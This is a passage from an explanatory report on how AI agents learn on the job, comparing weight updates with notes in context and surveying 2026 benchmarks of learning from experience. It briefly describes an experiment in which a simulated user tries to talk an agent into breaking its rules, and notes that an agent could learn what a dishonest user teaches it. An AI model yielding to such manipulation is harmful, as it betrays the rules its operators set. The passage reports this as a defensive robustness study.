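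More elaborate methods didn't solve the problem. Accuracy on the earlier facts was 13% after off-policy distillation and 27% to 31% after on-policy distillation, compared with 46% after direct training on varied examples. The researchers also tried keeping each new adapter at right angles to the old ones, which should help if overlapping updates cause the damage. Accuracy on the harder questions was 46.7% with this constraint and 44.4% without it, too small a difference to establish a benefit. The adapters overlapped by less than 1% even without the constraint, so it had little overlap to remove.

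Teaching the twenty facts with varied examples, which produced the 46% result, also made the model worse at other tasks. Its score on 100 unrelated questions in mathematics, general knowledge and following formats fell from 81.0% to 62.3%, and its accuracy in using facts that the researchers put in its prompt fell from 83.3% to 73.9%. An invoice agent that learned one fact a day this way would reach twenty within a month, and might by then be worse at using its own notes.

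For facts like these, supplying text is plainly better than training the model on them. The unmodified model scored 91% when the relevant fact was in its prompt, though under more lenient marking, and twenty facts fit on a single page. Most of the invented facts contradict what the model had already learned, which may make them harder to learn than workplace facts such as a supplier's billing habits.

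### When weight updates beat notes

A job involves procedures and judgement as well as facts. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared learning in context with learning in weights on 109 tasks, using Qwen3.5-9B, an open 9-billion-parameter model. The tasks came from four environments: a software repository, a simulated file system, a simulated science laboratory and a financial database.

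The agent worked through each environment's tasks one at a time, in five different orders. It made 16 attempts at each task, and the researchers scored them before it could learn from them, so the score reflected only learning from earlier tasks. It then made a second, unscored round of attempts to gain more experience. The best rule for using the context kept one full successful attempt at each task until the context was full. The weight updates used GRPO to train an adapter that carried over from task to task.

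| Environment | No learning | Reinforcement learning | Past attempts in context | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software repository | 13.4% | 21.8% | 33.4% | 37.6% |
| File system | 57.7% | 61.3% | 78.2% | 74.5% |
| Science laboratory | 15.6% | 31.8% | 53.2% | 58.1% |
| Financial database | 28.5% | 33.1% | 32.7% | 36.3% |
| Mean | 28.8% | 37.0% | 49.4% | 51.6% |

Most of the benefit came from putting past attempts in context. Adding reinforcement learning gained another 2.2 percentage points, which is not much larger than the uncertainty, since the two means have standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3. The gain appeared in four of the five task orders, but the file system results got worse. The evidence for a benefit is stronger when the context also included failed attempts. Adding reinforcement learning then raised success by 6.3 points and helped in all 20 combinations of environment and task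 order.

The agent seemed to learn different things from context and from training. With past attempts in context, it stopped looking up what it already knew, such as how to call the file system's functions, but it also skipped checks it still needed. One task was to split a $119 electricity bill four ways. In one attempt with past records in context, the agent requested $31.25 from each roommate and finished without checking. In another, an agent that had also been trained with reinforcement learning calculated the correct share, $29.75, and then read back its three requests. That agent succeeded in all 16 attempts, compared with 10 of 16 with context alone. Mirtaheri and colleagues found more checking after reinforcement learning in all four environments, though they didn't establish that the extra checking caused the higher scores.

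The balance may also shift toward the weights as experience accumulates. With failed attempts included, the context had room for only about three of the repository's 21 earlier tasks. In the financial database, which had twice as many tasks as any other environment, reinforcement learning alone did about as well as context alone. In a separate test on repository tasks the agent had already practised, it succeeded 43.8% of the time with both its memory and its changed weights. Without the memory it succeeded 32.1% of the time, so the weights had kept something useful. That test was a single run, and the agent may simply have memorised some solutions.

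Fallah and colleagues found a much larger advantage for weight updates. Their agent, built on Qwen3-8B, had to follow several complicated rules while another model, playing the user, tried to talk it into breaking them and changed tactics as the agent improved. The agent resisted 27.2% of the time without learning, 24.1% with examples from earlier conversations in context, and 75.2% after the best kind of weight update. The 75.2% figure includes scenarios from the agent's training. On scenarios it hadn't yet seen, the updated agent averaged 61.2%, compared with 28.3% for the version that learned in context.

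Much of the difference is probably due to what the agent lacked. In the repository or the laboratory, it mainly lacked information about its surroundings, which a record of an earlier attempt supplies. The agent under attack already had the rules but needed to follow them under pressure, and transcripts of old attacks don't help much if the next attack is different. Training can directly change how much weight the model gives to its instructions. An office job requires both information, such as where the credit notes are kept, and habits, such as checking totals even when a supplier says it's urgent.

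The kind of weight update matters too. The best method in CLaaS was SDPO, a form of distillation in which the model learns from a teacher, a copy of itself that has seen feedback on the attempt. On the 109 tasks, SDPO alone scored 27.1%, slightly below no learning. Mirtaheri and colleagues suggest that a teacher that has already seen a successful attempt may skip the exploration the student still needs. This would do less harm when an agent only has to refuse a request, because it has nothing to explore.

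*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* concludes that prompt-based methods are insufficient in most of its tests, which again used Qwen3-8B. One test followed facts on Wikipedia across monthly snapshots. With GEPA, which rewrites the model's instructions, the model learned the changed facts best, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26 (out of 1). GRPO produced smaller gains on the changed facts without that drop. A third method, SDFT, which trains the model to stay close to its previous version, halved the score on unchanged facts.

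But SDFT did best when the model moved through three unrelated subjects, and was the only method to finish at or above its starting score in all of them. It also did well at predicting share prices from annual company reports, each of which gives only a faint signal. It scored about 62% on later years. GRPO got worse at that task, probably because wrong reasoning often earned rewards by chance. The best method therefore depends on whether the agent has to replace old beliefs or gradually build on them.

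This evidence against text is weaker than it seems. GEPA and ACE, the study's other prompt-based method, condense hundreds of examples into one set of instructions or one playbook, then edit it for the next stage. Mirtaheri and colleagues kept whole records of past attempts, and Zhang and colleagues also found in puzzle experiments that raw records worked better than rewritten lessons. Some of the apparent advantage of weights over text may therefore come from the harm done by rewriting. When the study that tested GEPA and ACE used linked tasks in an email program, a playbook raised a larger model's success on three-step sequences from 32.4% to 46.5%. Fine-tuning raised the small model's success from zero to 40.0%, but that model learned from a stronger agent's successful work, not its own.

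### From small models to frontier models

Most of these results come from models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, though the email playbook ran on a model with 32 billion, and Liu and colleagues' models ranged from 1.7 billion to 27 billion. At least three of the studies turned off the model's step-by-step reasoning in their main tests. The leading commercial models are far more capable, and outside researchers can't freely experiment on their weights.

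The limited evidence on model size is mixed. O'Neill and colleagues found the same gap between reciting and using a fact at 8 billion parameters as at 4 billion. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the worst-remembered set of facts stayed at 84.9% of its original level over a full cycle of updates in a model with 1.7 billion parameters and at 92.8% or more in one with 8 billion, though the two models' starting files also differed. Fallah and colleagues, however, cite an earlier study in which larger models forgot more.

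Limited capacity is unlikely to be the main problem for a frontier model, whose weights already hold an enormous number of facts and skills. The model learned them mixed together during training, which helped keep new learning from overwriting old. Training it afterwards on one customer's experience, in the order it happens, loses that protection unless the developer also replays old data. Developers have the data and computing power to do this, but most customers don't.

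Stronger models also get more from text. The system that tested each claim in its skill file, described earlier, helped Claude Opus 4.6 but made the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 worse. If this is typical, text is a stronger alternative to weight updates in a frontier model than in Qwen3.5-9B. The 2.2-point gain from adding reinforcement learning could therefore shrink, or it could grow if a better model learns more from each attempt. The mechanism of interference should carry over to large models, because they also use the same weights for different tasks, but figures such as 1%, 46% and 51.6% shouldn't be read as estimates of a frontier model's performance.

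### Testing and serving a changed model

Liu and colleagues argue that the main drawback of continual learning in deployment is "loss of certification", not the computing it requires. A provider's benchmarks, safety tests and checks with other software apply only to one set of weights. If the provider updates the weights every week for each of 1,000 customers, it produces 52,000 new models a year.

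A quick check of each version wouldn't catch everything. Suppose the provider wants to notice if accuracy at some ability falls from 80% to 78%. With n questions before and after the update, the standard error of the difference is about

√(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / n)

so it takes about 3,200 questions each time for a 2-point drop to reach two standard errors. Using the same questions both times reduces the number, but the provider has to repeat the exercise for every ability it cares about. Harmful behaviour may be so rare that it needs far larger tests. An agent that learns from users might also learn something that a dishonest user wanted to teach it.

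Testing therefore adds to F, the cost of a custom training run in the earlier break-even calculation. If checking an update costs $500 and each use of the new skill saves $2, as assumed for the laboratory, the agent has to use the skill 250 times to pay for the check alone. An agent doing one invoice clerk's work might not learn anything that valuable from a weekly update.

Liu and colleagues propose a way to keep the tested version intact. Providers often store weights at low precision, so each stored value stands for a small range. If the possible values are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, then 0.3 stands for everything between 0.25 and 0.35. The method lets training move a weight only within its range, perhaps from 0.3 to 0.33, so rounding always gives back the original file exactly. The provider keeps the change in a separate file and can remove it by subtraction.

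This makes updates easy to undo, but the updated model still behaves differently, and Liu and colleagues say that the original test results don't carry over to it. Its score on HellaSwag, a standard test of common sense, fell by 13.7 points over a full cycle of updates. The provider still has to test the version customers are using. In the conference talk *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, Chan describes this as a major challenge, since many methods for evaluating a model or making it behave as intended assume a single base model that doesn't change.

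Serving a separate model to each customer is expensive too. A model with 100 billion parameters, for example, takes up 200 GB at 2 bytes per parameter, so 1,000 full copies need 200 TB. Storing the copies costs less than running them. A server has to read the weights from its chips' memory to produce each word, and one read can serve dozens of customers at once if they share the same weights. With separate weights, each customer needs its own chips, which sit idle when that customer has no work.

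Adapters avoid most of this. An adapter with 1% as many numbers as the full model takes up 2 GB, and a server can run one shared model for all customers and add each customer's adapter to it. The saving disappears if the provider merges every adapter into the main weights before training the next, as O'Neill and colleagues did. Training also needs chips. CLaaS used two Nvidia H100s, one to serve the 8-billion-parameter model and one to train it. Running both continuously would cost about $3,650 a month, assuming each rents for $2.50 an hour, and a frontier model would need many more chips. Combining updates from many copies into one model would spread these costs.

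### Sutton's claim that forgetting is curable

Rich Sutton thinks most of these methods patch an approach that was wrong from the start. According to Patel's introduction to the interview *Richard Sutton*, Sutton believes language models can't learn on the job however large they get, so AI needs a new architecture that would let agents learn as they go, without a separate training phase. This year Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed co-founded Oak Lab, a company to build such agents. Nichols (2026), in *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, reports that the company hopes eventually to run one on 20 watts.

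Sutton and Javed base their argument for continuous learning on what they call the big world hypothesis. It holds that the world is so much more complicated than any agent or simulator that every model of it is an approximation, so the agent has to keep correcting its model. This fits the invoice job well, since no training set could contain every supplier's habits or keep up with changes in them. The hypothesis supports the need for learning on the job, but it doesn't show that catastrophic forgetting can be solved.

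For that, according to Sequoia Capital, Sutton relies on the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm he developed with colleagues. It regularly resets a few of a network's least useful units so that they can learn something new. But the evidence for it mostly concerns loss of plasticity, in which a network can no longer learn well, rather than forgetting, in which it loses what it has already learned. Sutton and Dohare report in *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* that when standard networks keep training on new material, "learning slows, eventually to a very low level". Liu and colleagues' model kept its old facts but took in fewer new ones, so it lost plasticity without forgetting much. Resetting units could restore its ability to learn, but wouldn't by itself protect anything it knew.

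Sutton and Dohare also say that better algorithms for continual learning "are not hard to find" once researchers look for them. They regard using replay as an admission that standard deep learning doesn't work for continual learning. Doing without replay is a demanding standard, since it did the most to reduce forgetting in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

*The OaK Architecture* (2025), published by Amii, the Canadian institute where Sutton works, describes a more recent design of his that bears more directly on forgetting. Every component learns continually, and each weight has its own step size, which the system also learns. In the freight example, suppose that w_s learns at a tenth of the speed of w_A. Training on A then raises w_s to only about 0.09 and w_A to 0.91, so B's score rises to 0.09 instead of 0.5. The model would still learn about suppliers in general, though slowly, and one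 unusual supplier would do little damage.

The hard part is learning how fast each of billions of weights should change, since a weight that should change slowly for one lesson may need to change quickly for another. A convincing test would train a network as large as a language model on a long series of jobs without replay, then show that it could still do the earliest ones. Oak Lab has had only a few months to attempt such a test.

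## How much current agents improve with experience

Comparing ways of storing experience doesn't show how much a working agent improves overall. An agent that does well at the end of a long job may have learned a lot, or it may have been able to do the job from the start. Four benchmarks published in 2026 address this question. In short text games, the best agents improve about as much as the best human players. On tasks closer to office work, they achieve perhaps a quarter of the possible improvement, and experience sometimes makes them worse.

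### Separating learning from skill

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, run each agent twice on the same sequence of tasks. In one run the agent keeps its experience of earlier tasks, and the other is the stateless baseline. The gain on task t is the difference in reward:

g_t = r_t(with experience) − r_t(without)

Whatever makes a task easy or hard for that agent affects both runs, so the subtraction removes it. To compare jobs with different scoring scales, Asawa and colleagues divide the average gain by the agent's headroom, which is the distance between its stateless score and the highest possible score:

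normalised gain = (R_with − R_without) / (R_max − R_without)

In one job, the agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of Amazon product reviews. The column names are cryptic, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other products. The agent can run up to 15 queries per question. A correct answer scores 1 minus the fraction of those queries it used, and a wrong answer scores 0.

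Claude Code, running the model Claude Sonnet 4.6, earned 22.053 points out of 40 with experience and 8.2 without. Its normalised gain was

(22.053 − 8.2) / (40 − 8.2) = 13.853 / 31.8 ≈ 43.6%

Needing fewer queries probably explains only part of this improvement. An agent that already knows which table and column hold verified purchases can count them with one query and earn 0.93, while an agent that needs three queries earns 0.80. The average reward rose by 0.35 per question, far more than this difference of 0.13. Asawa and colleagues found that the stateless score often fell to zero with the same model in a simpler harness, so experience seems to have helped mainly by preventing failures.

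The headroom in this job is also somewhat unrealistic, because a perfect score requires answering every question without looking at the data. If each question takes at least one query in practice, the highest possible score is 37.3 and the gain is about 48% of the headroom. Experts reviewed the jobs for realism, but the benchmark has no scores from people doing them, so nobody knows what share of the headroom a good employee would gain.

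A large gain doesn't guarantee good work either. Of the twelve agents Asawa and colleagues tested, the one that improved most in a job forecasting patients' survival still finished with the lowest score, because it had started so badly. An employer would need to know both how much an agent improves and how good it becomes.

### Six jobs with something to discover

Asawa and colleagues built each job around facts or patterns that a model can't know beforehand but can learn as it works. The simplest design, which kept the full history in Claude Sonnet 4.6's context, had the best overall result. The table gives that design's total scores for each job, with the last column calculated from the others.

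| Job | Tasks | Without experience | With experience | Highest possible | Share of headroom gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting furniture sales | 12 | 5.18 | 10.02 | 12 | 71% |
| Querying the review database | 40 | 6.53 | 15.01 | 40 | 25% |
| Mapping radio transmitters | 90 | 19.76 | 36.58 | 90 | 24% |
| Fixing bugs in two code projects | 19 | 7.05 | 9.76 | 19 | 23% |
| Forecasting survival from medical studies | 20 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 3.24 | 7% |
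| Playing poker against fixed opponents | 120 | 316.7 | 339.9 | 1,139 | 3% |

The average is 25.4%, but nearly half of it comes from sales forecasting. Without that job the average would be about 16%.

Much of the gain in the sales result may come from keeping old files. Each year the agent receives one shop's sales for the previous year, and the company's system discards older files. By the fourth year, an agent with experience has several years of data from different shops, whereas a stateless agent has only one year. Most employers would store these files anyway, and a stateless agent could then read them.

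Record-keeping also helps in the radio job. Transmitters go silent for long periods, so an agent that remembers earlier scans can list the ones it can't currently detect. Gains were much smaller where the agent had to work out a pattern from ambiguous evidence, so this agent was better at remembering information than at drawing conclusions from it. In the poker job, the pattern is each opponent's fixed strategy, which a careful player could exploit. The medical job requires combining five studies that each cover a biased sample of patients and use different names for the same measurements, and the agents received no scores along the way.

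The modest gain in coding fits Amodei's view of that job, since a stateless agent can reread the code each time. But the stateless agent earned only 37% of the possible points, so it had plenty of room to improve. Four of the twelve agents did worse at coding with experience than without it.

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain history outperforms dedicated memory systems. That is broadly true, but the comparison depends on the model.

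| Model | Plain history | Notepad the model rewrites | Mem0 | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 18.2% | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 7.8% | 20.2% | 8.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | 9.4% | not tested | not tested |

Mem0, which extracts short memories and retrieves the ten most relevant at each step, gained as much as plain history. ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons, cost more than three times as much to run as plain history with the same model and gained less than half as much. Some of these differences could be due to chance, since the confidence interval for GPT-5.4 with plain history extends 9.1 points either way. The researchers also ran each stateless baseline only once, but averaged most of the runs with experience over five attempts.

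The value of a memory design depends heavily on the job, which the averages don't show. With a notepad, Sonnet 4.6 made the best sales forecasts of any agent and gained 75% of its headroom. At poker, the same model with the same kind of notepad won 115 big blinds (the larger of poker's two forced bets), compared with 317 when it had no experience. An employer who tested the notepad only on forecasting would not have foreseen the poker result.

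### Hidden rules and human players

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models and compared them with people. The researchers wrote 20 text games whose rules players have to discover, some of them deliberately contrary to common sense. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work doesn't, so a model can't succeed by recalling how offices usually work.

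Each agent played a game five times in a row, or ten times for the five hardest games, and then repeated the whole series twice from scratch. Li and colleagues express scores as a percentage of a reference score, usually the best possible one. They define learning gain as the average score on the last two attempts minus the average on the first two, or the last three minus the first three for the hardest games.

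This measure compares late attempts with early ones, while Asawa and colleagues' gain uses a stateless run as the baseline. Li and colleagues also tested three models without any memory of earlier attempts. The learning gain was −5.1 points for Claude Opus 5, 0.3 for Kimi K3 and −0.1 for GPT-5 Mini, so repetition alone doesn't seem to raise scores. These agents aren't a matched baseline for the results below because they used a more basic harness than the strongest agents did.

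| Player | Best score | Average score | Learning gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | +27.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 | +23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 | +23.8 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max in OpenCode | 72.5 | 51.1 | +25.2 |
| Best human on each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | +21.6 |
| Top five humans on each game | 75.1 | 47.1 | +17.1 |
| Average of all human players | 43.6 | 31.2 | +10.4 |

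Li and colleagues used OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, as a common harness. In it, Opus 5.5 and Astra gained slightly more than the best humans but reached lower peaks. Li and colleagues also fitted a straight line to each player's scores, and by that measure the best humans improved more, by 7.3 points per attempt, compared with 5.2 for Opus 5.5 and 5.9 for Astra.

The best-human score of 84.3 is an average of the top students' scores on 20 games. Between 21 and 30 college students played each game, and the researchers picked the one with the highest score after everyone had finished. An agent's best score is instead an average over the peaks of its three series. Picking the top student on each game raises the human score considerably. If students' best scores on a game follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 21 points, the top score among 25 students will on average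 be about 41 points above the mean, which is the gap between 43.6 and 84.3. Luck as well as skill can produce such a spread in students' scores.

The typical student is a better match for an ordinary new employee. Opus 5.5 reached almost twice that student's best score and improved more than twice as much over the same number of attempts. This is direct evidence about sample efficiency, and it suggests that Greenblatt's complaint that models gain little from each lesson no longer holds for the best models when they learn in context from a short text game.

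The conditions favoured the agents in some ways. They could write programs, which helped in a game about predicting a hidden machine's outputs, while the students could use neither code nor AI tools. The students were paid to take part, with a bonus for top scores, but some still seem to have lost interest. In the prediction game, the two highest-scoring students ran 40 and 17 tests on their first attempts and none on their last. An employee with a salary and a manager might try harder. The games are also entirely text-based and give prompt, reliable feedback, both of which are less common in real jobs.

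The harness made almost as much difference as the choice of model. Moving GPT-5.6-Sol from OpenCode to Codex raised its best score from 57.0 to 74.3 and its learning gain from 14.5 to 22.2. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because developers train their models in their own harnesses and fit the harnesses to the models. Experiments in a generic harness may therefore underestimate how well a commercial product learns.

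### Long sequences of professional work

*Continual Learning Exam* comes closer to a real job. Professionals wrote 120 sequences of five assignments, with each sequence set in one role. In one sequence, the agent maintains an old processor design. It lists the bug fixes that affect the company's chips, measures one bug's effects, adapts the fixes to the old design, prepares evidence for a security review, and writes a notice for customers about chips already sold. Later assignments draw on the results of earlier ones.

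The agent must pass each assignment to reach the next, and any assignment it doesn't reach counts as a failure. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the 600 assignments and finished 23.3% of the sequences. It could revise each failed submission once, after learning which broad category of requirements it had missed. With only one submission per assignment, it passed 42.2% and finished 20.0%.

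These figures don't measure learning, because the benchmark has no stateless baseline. Its developers acknowledge that isolating the value of knowledge carried between sequences would require a matched run that resets the harness before each sequence. They also report no human scores, so readers can't compare the 23.3% with how people in these roles would perform.

A simple calculation shows how little the score reveals about learning. A submission passes only if it meets every item on a checklist, which has about 19 items for the first assignment and 37 for the fifth, or 134 over the whole sequence. Imagine a worker who never learns but gets each item right 99% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of passing the first assignment is

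0.99^19 ≈ 83%

and the chance of finishing the sequence is

0.99^134 ≈ 26%

Given the average checklist lengths, this worker would pass about 53% of all assignments. The best system's results are slightly lower, at 47.7% and 23.3%. A careful worker with no memory for lessons could therefore get similar scores. The system may still have learned something, since its errors are unlikely to be independent and later assignments may be harder.

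Pass rates also rose later in a sequence of assignments, but the rise overstates how much the agents learned. Among agents that passed the first assignment, the median pass rate on the second was 55%. Among those that passed the fourth, the median on the fifth was 80%. Experience may have helped, but the 80% figure covers only the sequences that suited the agents well enough for them to get that far.

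Revision raised Opus 5's pass rate by 5.5 percentage points and Claude Sonnet 5's by 13.2. These gains are also hard to interpret, because an agent may succeed on a second attempt because it learned from the feedback or just because it had another try.

The benchmark could measure learning within a sequence of assignments without much new material, because researchers can start an agent at a later assignment with the earlier results already in place. They could have one agent do the first three assignments, give another only the finished files from those assignments, and compare their work on the fourth. Any advantage for the first agent would come from what it remembered beyond the files, just as an employee who has worked on a project from the start may remember things that a replacement wouldn't find in the files.

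*ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does use a stateless baseline. Its 500 tasks are split into five sequences of 100, one each for law, healthcare, finance, mathematics and office work, and each sequence goes from easier to harder tasks. After each task the agent received feedback and could write or revise skill files.

Experience improved performance in 14 of 15 combinations of model and field. Overall, scores were 16.9% higher than the baseline, but this isn't comparable with Asawa and colleagues' 25.4%, which is a share of headroom. If the baseline is a fraction b of the maximum, a 16.9% relative improvement amounts to

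0.169 × b / (1 − b)

of the headroom. That is 7% if b is 0.3, 17% if it is 0.5 and 39% if it is 0.7.

The skill files added little on average. In the three fields where Guan and colleagues compared the two approaches, agents that kept only their earlier context scored 0.605 out of 1, and agents that also maintained skill files scored 0.602. Skill files did help on some tasks that needed a repeatable procedure or an exact output format. Weaker models tended to write many narrow files. GPT-4o, now an old model, wrote 384 across the five fields and reused them less often than GPT-5.3-Codex reused its 205.

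Guan and colleagues took their tasks from existing benchmarks such as GAIA and OlympiadBench. The models probably had most of the relevant skills already, so the results are better evidence of how well they adapt to a series of familiar problems and how those are marked than of how well they learn local knowledge. The consistency of the gain is encouraging, but a workplace with its own practices would be a harder test.

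### How the learning goes wrong

Agents in these experiments often drew firm conclusions from too little evidence. In one of Li and colleagues' games, players combine ingredients into more and more valuable gems. An agent using Opus 5 tried combining jade with opal and got worthless slag. Its harness, which rewrites the agent's instructions after each attempt, then added a rule against combining gems at that level or the next one up. The rule covered combinations the agent had never tried, including one that would have worked. The agent's scores over five attempts were 46, 81, 83, 83 and 83.

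A wrong belief of this kind persists because the agent stops doing anything that could disprove it. Keeping the raw history helps only if the agent rereads it. Another Opus 5 agent played the same game in OpenCode, where it could reread its earlier moves, and still wrote "never combine tier-3 gems" after a failure. It then treated its list of recipes as complete and repeated a plan that scored 426 of a possible 791 points.

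The invoice agent could make the same mistake. A supplier might reject one query about a missing credit note because the email went to the wrong department. If the agent concludes that this supplier doesn't issue credit notes, it will stop asking, and nothing in its later work will reveal the error.

Li and colleagues argue that people explore more than agents do. In games that stayed the same from one attempt to the next, they measured how similar a player's consecutive action sequences were, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.54 for the top three humans and 0.66 for the agents. After a drop in score, the humans set a new personal best on the next attempt 13 times out of 39 (33%), compared with 52 out of 238 (22%) for the agents.

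This evidence is weaker than it appears. The researchers chose humans who had reached high scores, which makes successful recoveries more likely in that group. The agents were all versions of Opus 5 in fairly rigid harnesses, and one version had no memory of earlier attempts. The difference in recovery rates is only about 1.4 standard errors. Still, the game records contain clear cases of agents that settled too early.

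Agents can also give too much weight to the latest result, as if they had no data from earlier years. In the sales job, one agent decided it had overestimated demand in New York and forecast flat sales of about 228 king-size bed frames a year. When its score slipped from 0.945 to 0.936, it concluded that it had underestimated demand, and its next forecast had sales rising from 321 frames to 580 over five years. The underlying growth rate never changed.

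In other cases, the agent had useful experience but didn't recognise that it applied. On its fifteenth study, one agent in the medical job had to give estimates for 36 groups of patients. The study lacked the measurements that defined 28 of those groups, but earlier studies had included them. The agent decided that the definitions belonged to another study and gave all 28 groups the same figures, which earned it almost nothing.

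Changes in the environment make all this harder. Halfway through the database job, the company migrates its data, putting updated electronics prices in a new column and leaving the old one in place. A query that worked before the migration still runs without an error, but its answer is out of date. Asawa and colleagues found that agents often kept early, incorrect beliefs even after feedback that their answers were wrong.

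One study measured the gain on the first task after each change separately from the gain on the tasks that followed. Agents that used ACE, and GPT-5.4 with plain history, improved while conditions stayed the same but lost nearly all of that gain on the first task after a change. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad kept the most of its gain across changes but adapted less well afterwards. A firm whose suppliers and systems change every few weeks would want an agent that both keeps its gains and adapts well.

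Li and colleagues tested a milder change, in which the rules of a game stay the same but the characters, menus or layouts are new each time. This resembles most office work, where every invoice is different but the same rules may apply. The table shows how many points each agent gained per attempt.

| Agent | Same situation each time | New situation each time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 4.30 | 3.77 |
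| Claude Opus 5 in OpenCode | 4.10 | 3.51 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max in OpenCode | 3.16 | 3.57 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol in OpenCode | 3.72 | 1.78 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 in OpenCode | 4.90 | 2.23 |

Sonnet 5 learned fastest when nothing changed, but its learning speed fell by more than half when the details varied. In the office game, Opus 5 worked out which objects on a boss's desk predicted what that boss would reward, so it could apply the rule to a boss it had never met, while Sonnet 5 tested each new boss from scratch. In a game about choosing dishes for a king, one GPT-5 Mini agent remembered which choice had worked but didn't learn why. In three of its five attempts, it served the first dish on the menu at every banquet, although the menus changed and the king had rejected dishes in that position.

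This is the weakness in generalising that Sutskever complained about. The better models in this experiment mostly learned rules they could apply to new cases, so the problem may shrink as models improve.

An agent can know a rule and still plan badly with it. In a game about assigning guests to haunted rooms, an Opus 5 agent correctly stated which guests couldn't stay in which rooms, but it gave each guest the first safe room and left a later guest with nowhere to stay. On the next attempt, it held back rooms for the guests with the fewest options. Experience improved its planning here, but a bit more thought would have prevented the failure.

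### From dozens of tasks to months of work

All these experiments are short compared with a job. Asawa and colleagues' sequences range from 12 sales forecasts to 120 hands of poker. Li and colleagues' games last five or ten attempts. In the best run on *Continual Learning Exam*, the agent worked for 58.9 hours across all 120 sequences, or about half an hour on each.

Short tests especially favour plain history. It did well in Asawa and colleagues' experiments partly because a few dozen tasks fit into the context window with little or nothing lost. Six months of invoices wouldn't fit, and the methods that keep only part of the record did no better than plain history in most of these comparisons. In Zhang and colleagues' puzzle experiments, GPT-5.5's notes first helped and then did harm over 400 steps, so a small advantage after 50 tasks might not last for 5,000.

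A real job also gives an agent more to learn from. For example, the same suppliers send invoices every month, so a lesson that saves a minute can help hundreds of times, and the agent has many more chances to notice that it believes something wrong. A sequence of 19 bug fixes split between two projects gives an agent little time to benefit from knowing either project.

How long agents keep improving may matter more than how much they improve in the first few attempts. In the sales job, Sonnet 4.6's advantage from experience appeared by the third forecast and then stayed about the same. There may have been nothing more to learn. But if agents typically pick up the obvious lessons in the first few tasks and then stop learning, they could match a new employee for a week and still fall far behind over a year. Safelite's installers were still improving months after they started, long after any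 of these tests would have ended.

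## Copies that share what each one learns

An agent that picks up only a few lessons a month will fall behind a new employee, but a thousand such agents might keep up if each could use what all the others had learned. People have to explain or demonstrate what they know, which takes time and loses detail, whereas a company can copy a file or a set of weights exactly. Sharing could therefore put agents ahead of new employees in skills that are useful in many workplaces. It helps much less with knowledge specific to one workplace, because only the few copies working there can collect it.

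### Cloning, pooling and merging

Cloning means copying one experienced instance together with its saved state. Suppose an invoice agent has spent four months building a good file of notes. The company can start nine more agents on the same weights with the same file, and all nine begin from the point the first one had reached. This is possible now and costs almost nothing, but the clones know only what is in the notes, and the company still has to wait four months for the first agent to learn. Clones also inherit memories meant for one agent, so all ten might remember promising to phone the same supplier.

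Pooling means that many instances write lessons to one store and read from it. If one instance learns about the freight line on Monday, the others can look it up on Tuesday. The store needs good search, rules about who may read and write, and a way to handle duplicates and contradictions. One such system is Spark, the memory service tested in *Learning on the Job*. Without human editors, it treats a repeated lesson as further evidence for the existing one, removes outdated lessons, and derives more general rules from groups of related lessons.

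Merging puts the experience of many instances into one set of weights, which all of them then use. It requires access to the weights, computing power for training, records from many instances, and a fresh round of tests before release. The simplest method is to average the changes:

θ′ = θ + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ)/n

where Δᵢ is the change in the weights that copy i's experience produced. If every copy takes one small training step from the same weights, on the same amount of data, the result is the same as one step on all the data at once. Developers already spread the training of large models over thousands of chips in roughly this way.

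The average is less reliable if the copies train separately for longer. In the three-weight freight model, suppose one copy trains fully on supplier A and another on supplier B. The first raises w_s and w_A to 0.5, and the second changes nothing, because B's score is already right. Averaging them gives A a score of 0.5 instead of 1 and B a score of 0.25 instead of 0, so the merged model has only half learned A's score and has made B's less accurate. If the copies keep training and averaging, the scores reach about 0.97 and 0.03 after ten rounds. Frequent merging reduces forgetting because it mixes the two suppliers' data much as ordinary training would.

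Averaging also dilutes rare lessons. When one copy in a thousand learns something, the merged model receives a thousandth of that copy's change.

### The case that sharing reverses the disadvantage

The neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton (2023) argues in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* that digital minds have an enormous advantage over biological ones in sharing knowledge. What a brain learns depends on that particular brain, so a person can pass on her knowledge only by getting others to imitate her, which Hinton calls slow and painful. Digital computers can run exactly the same model on many machines, so thousands of identical agents can each study different data and then average their weight changes. Hinton thinks this is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

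This is a good explanation of how models come to know so much before release. In most products, though, the experience of deployed copies doesn't change the weights, so the copies have nothing to average. The data also differs, because developers select and clean the text they train on, while the record of a day's work in an office may contain no clear sign of what went well.

The Dwarkesh Podcast essay *What fully automated firms will look like*, which Patel developed with the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, describes a hypothetical company in which AIs fill every job and use all three operations. The company could run a million copies of its best engineer, with her judgement and tacit knowledge, or copy a whole team that works well together. Because the cost of training would be spread over all the copies, the company could afford to give them much deeper expertise than any human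 employee has, including close knowledge of every system it uses.

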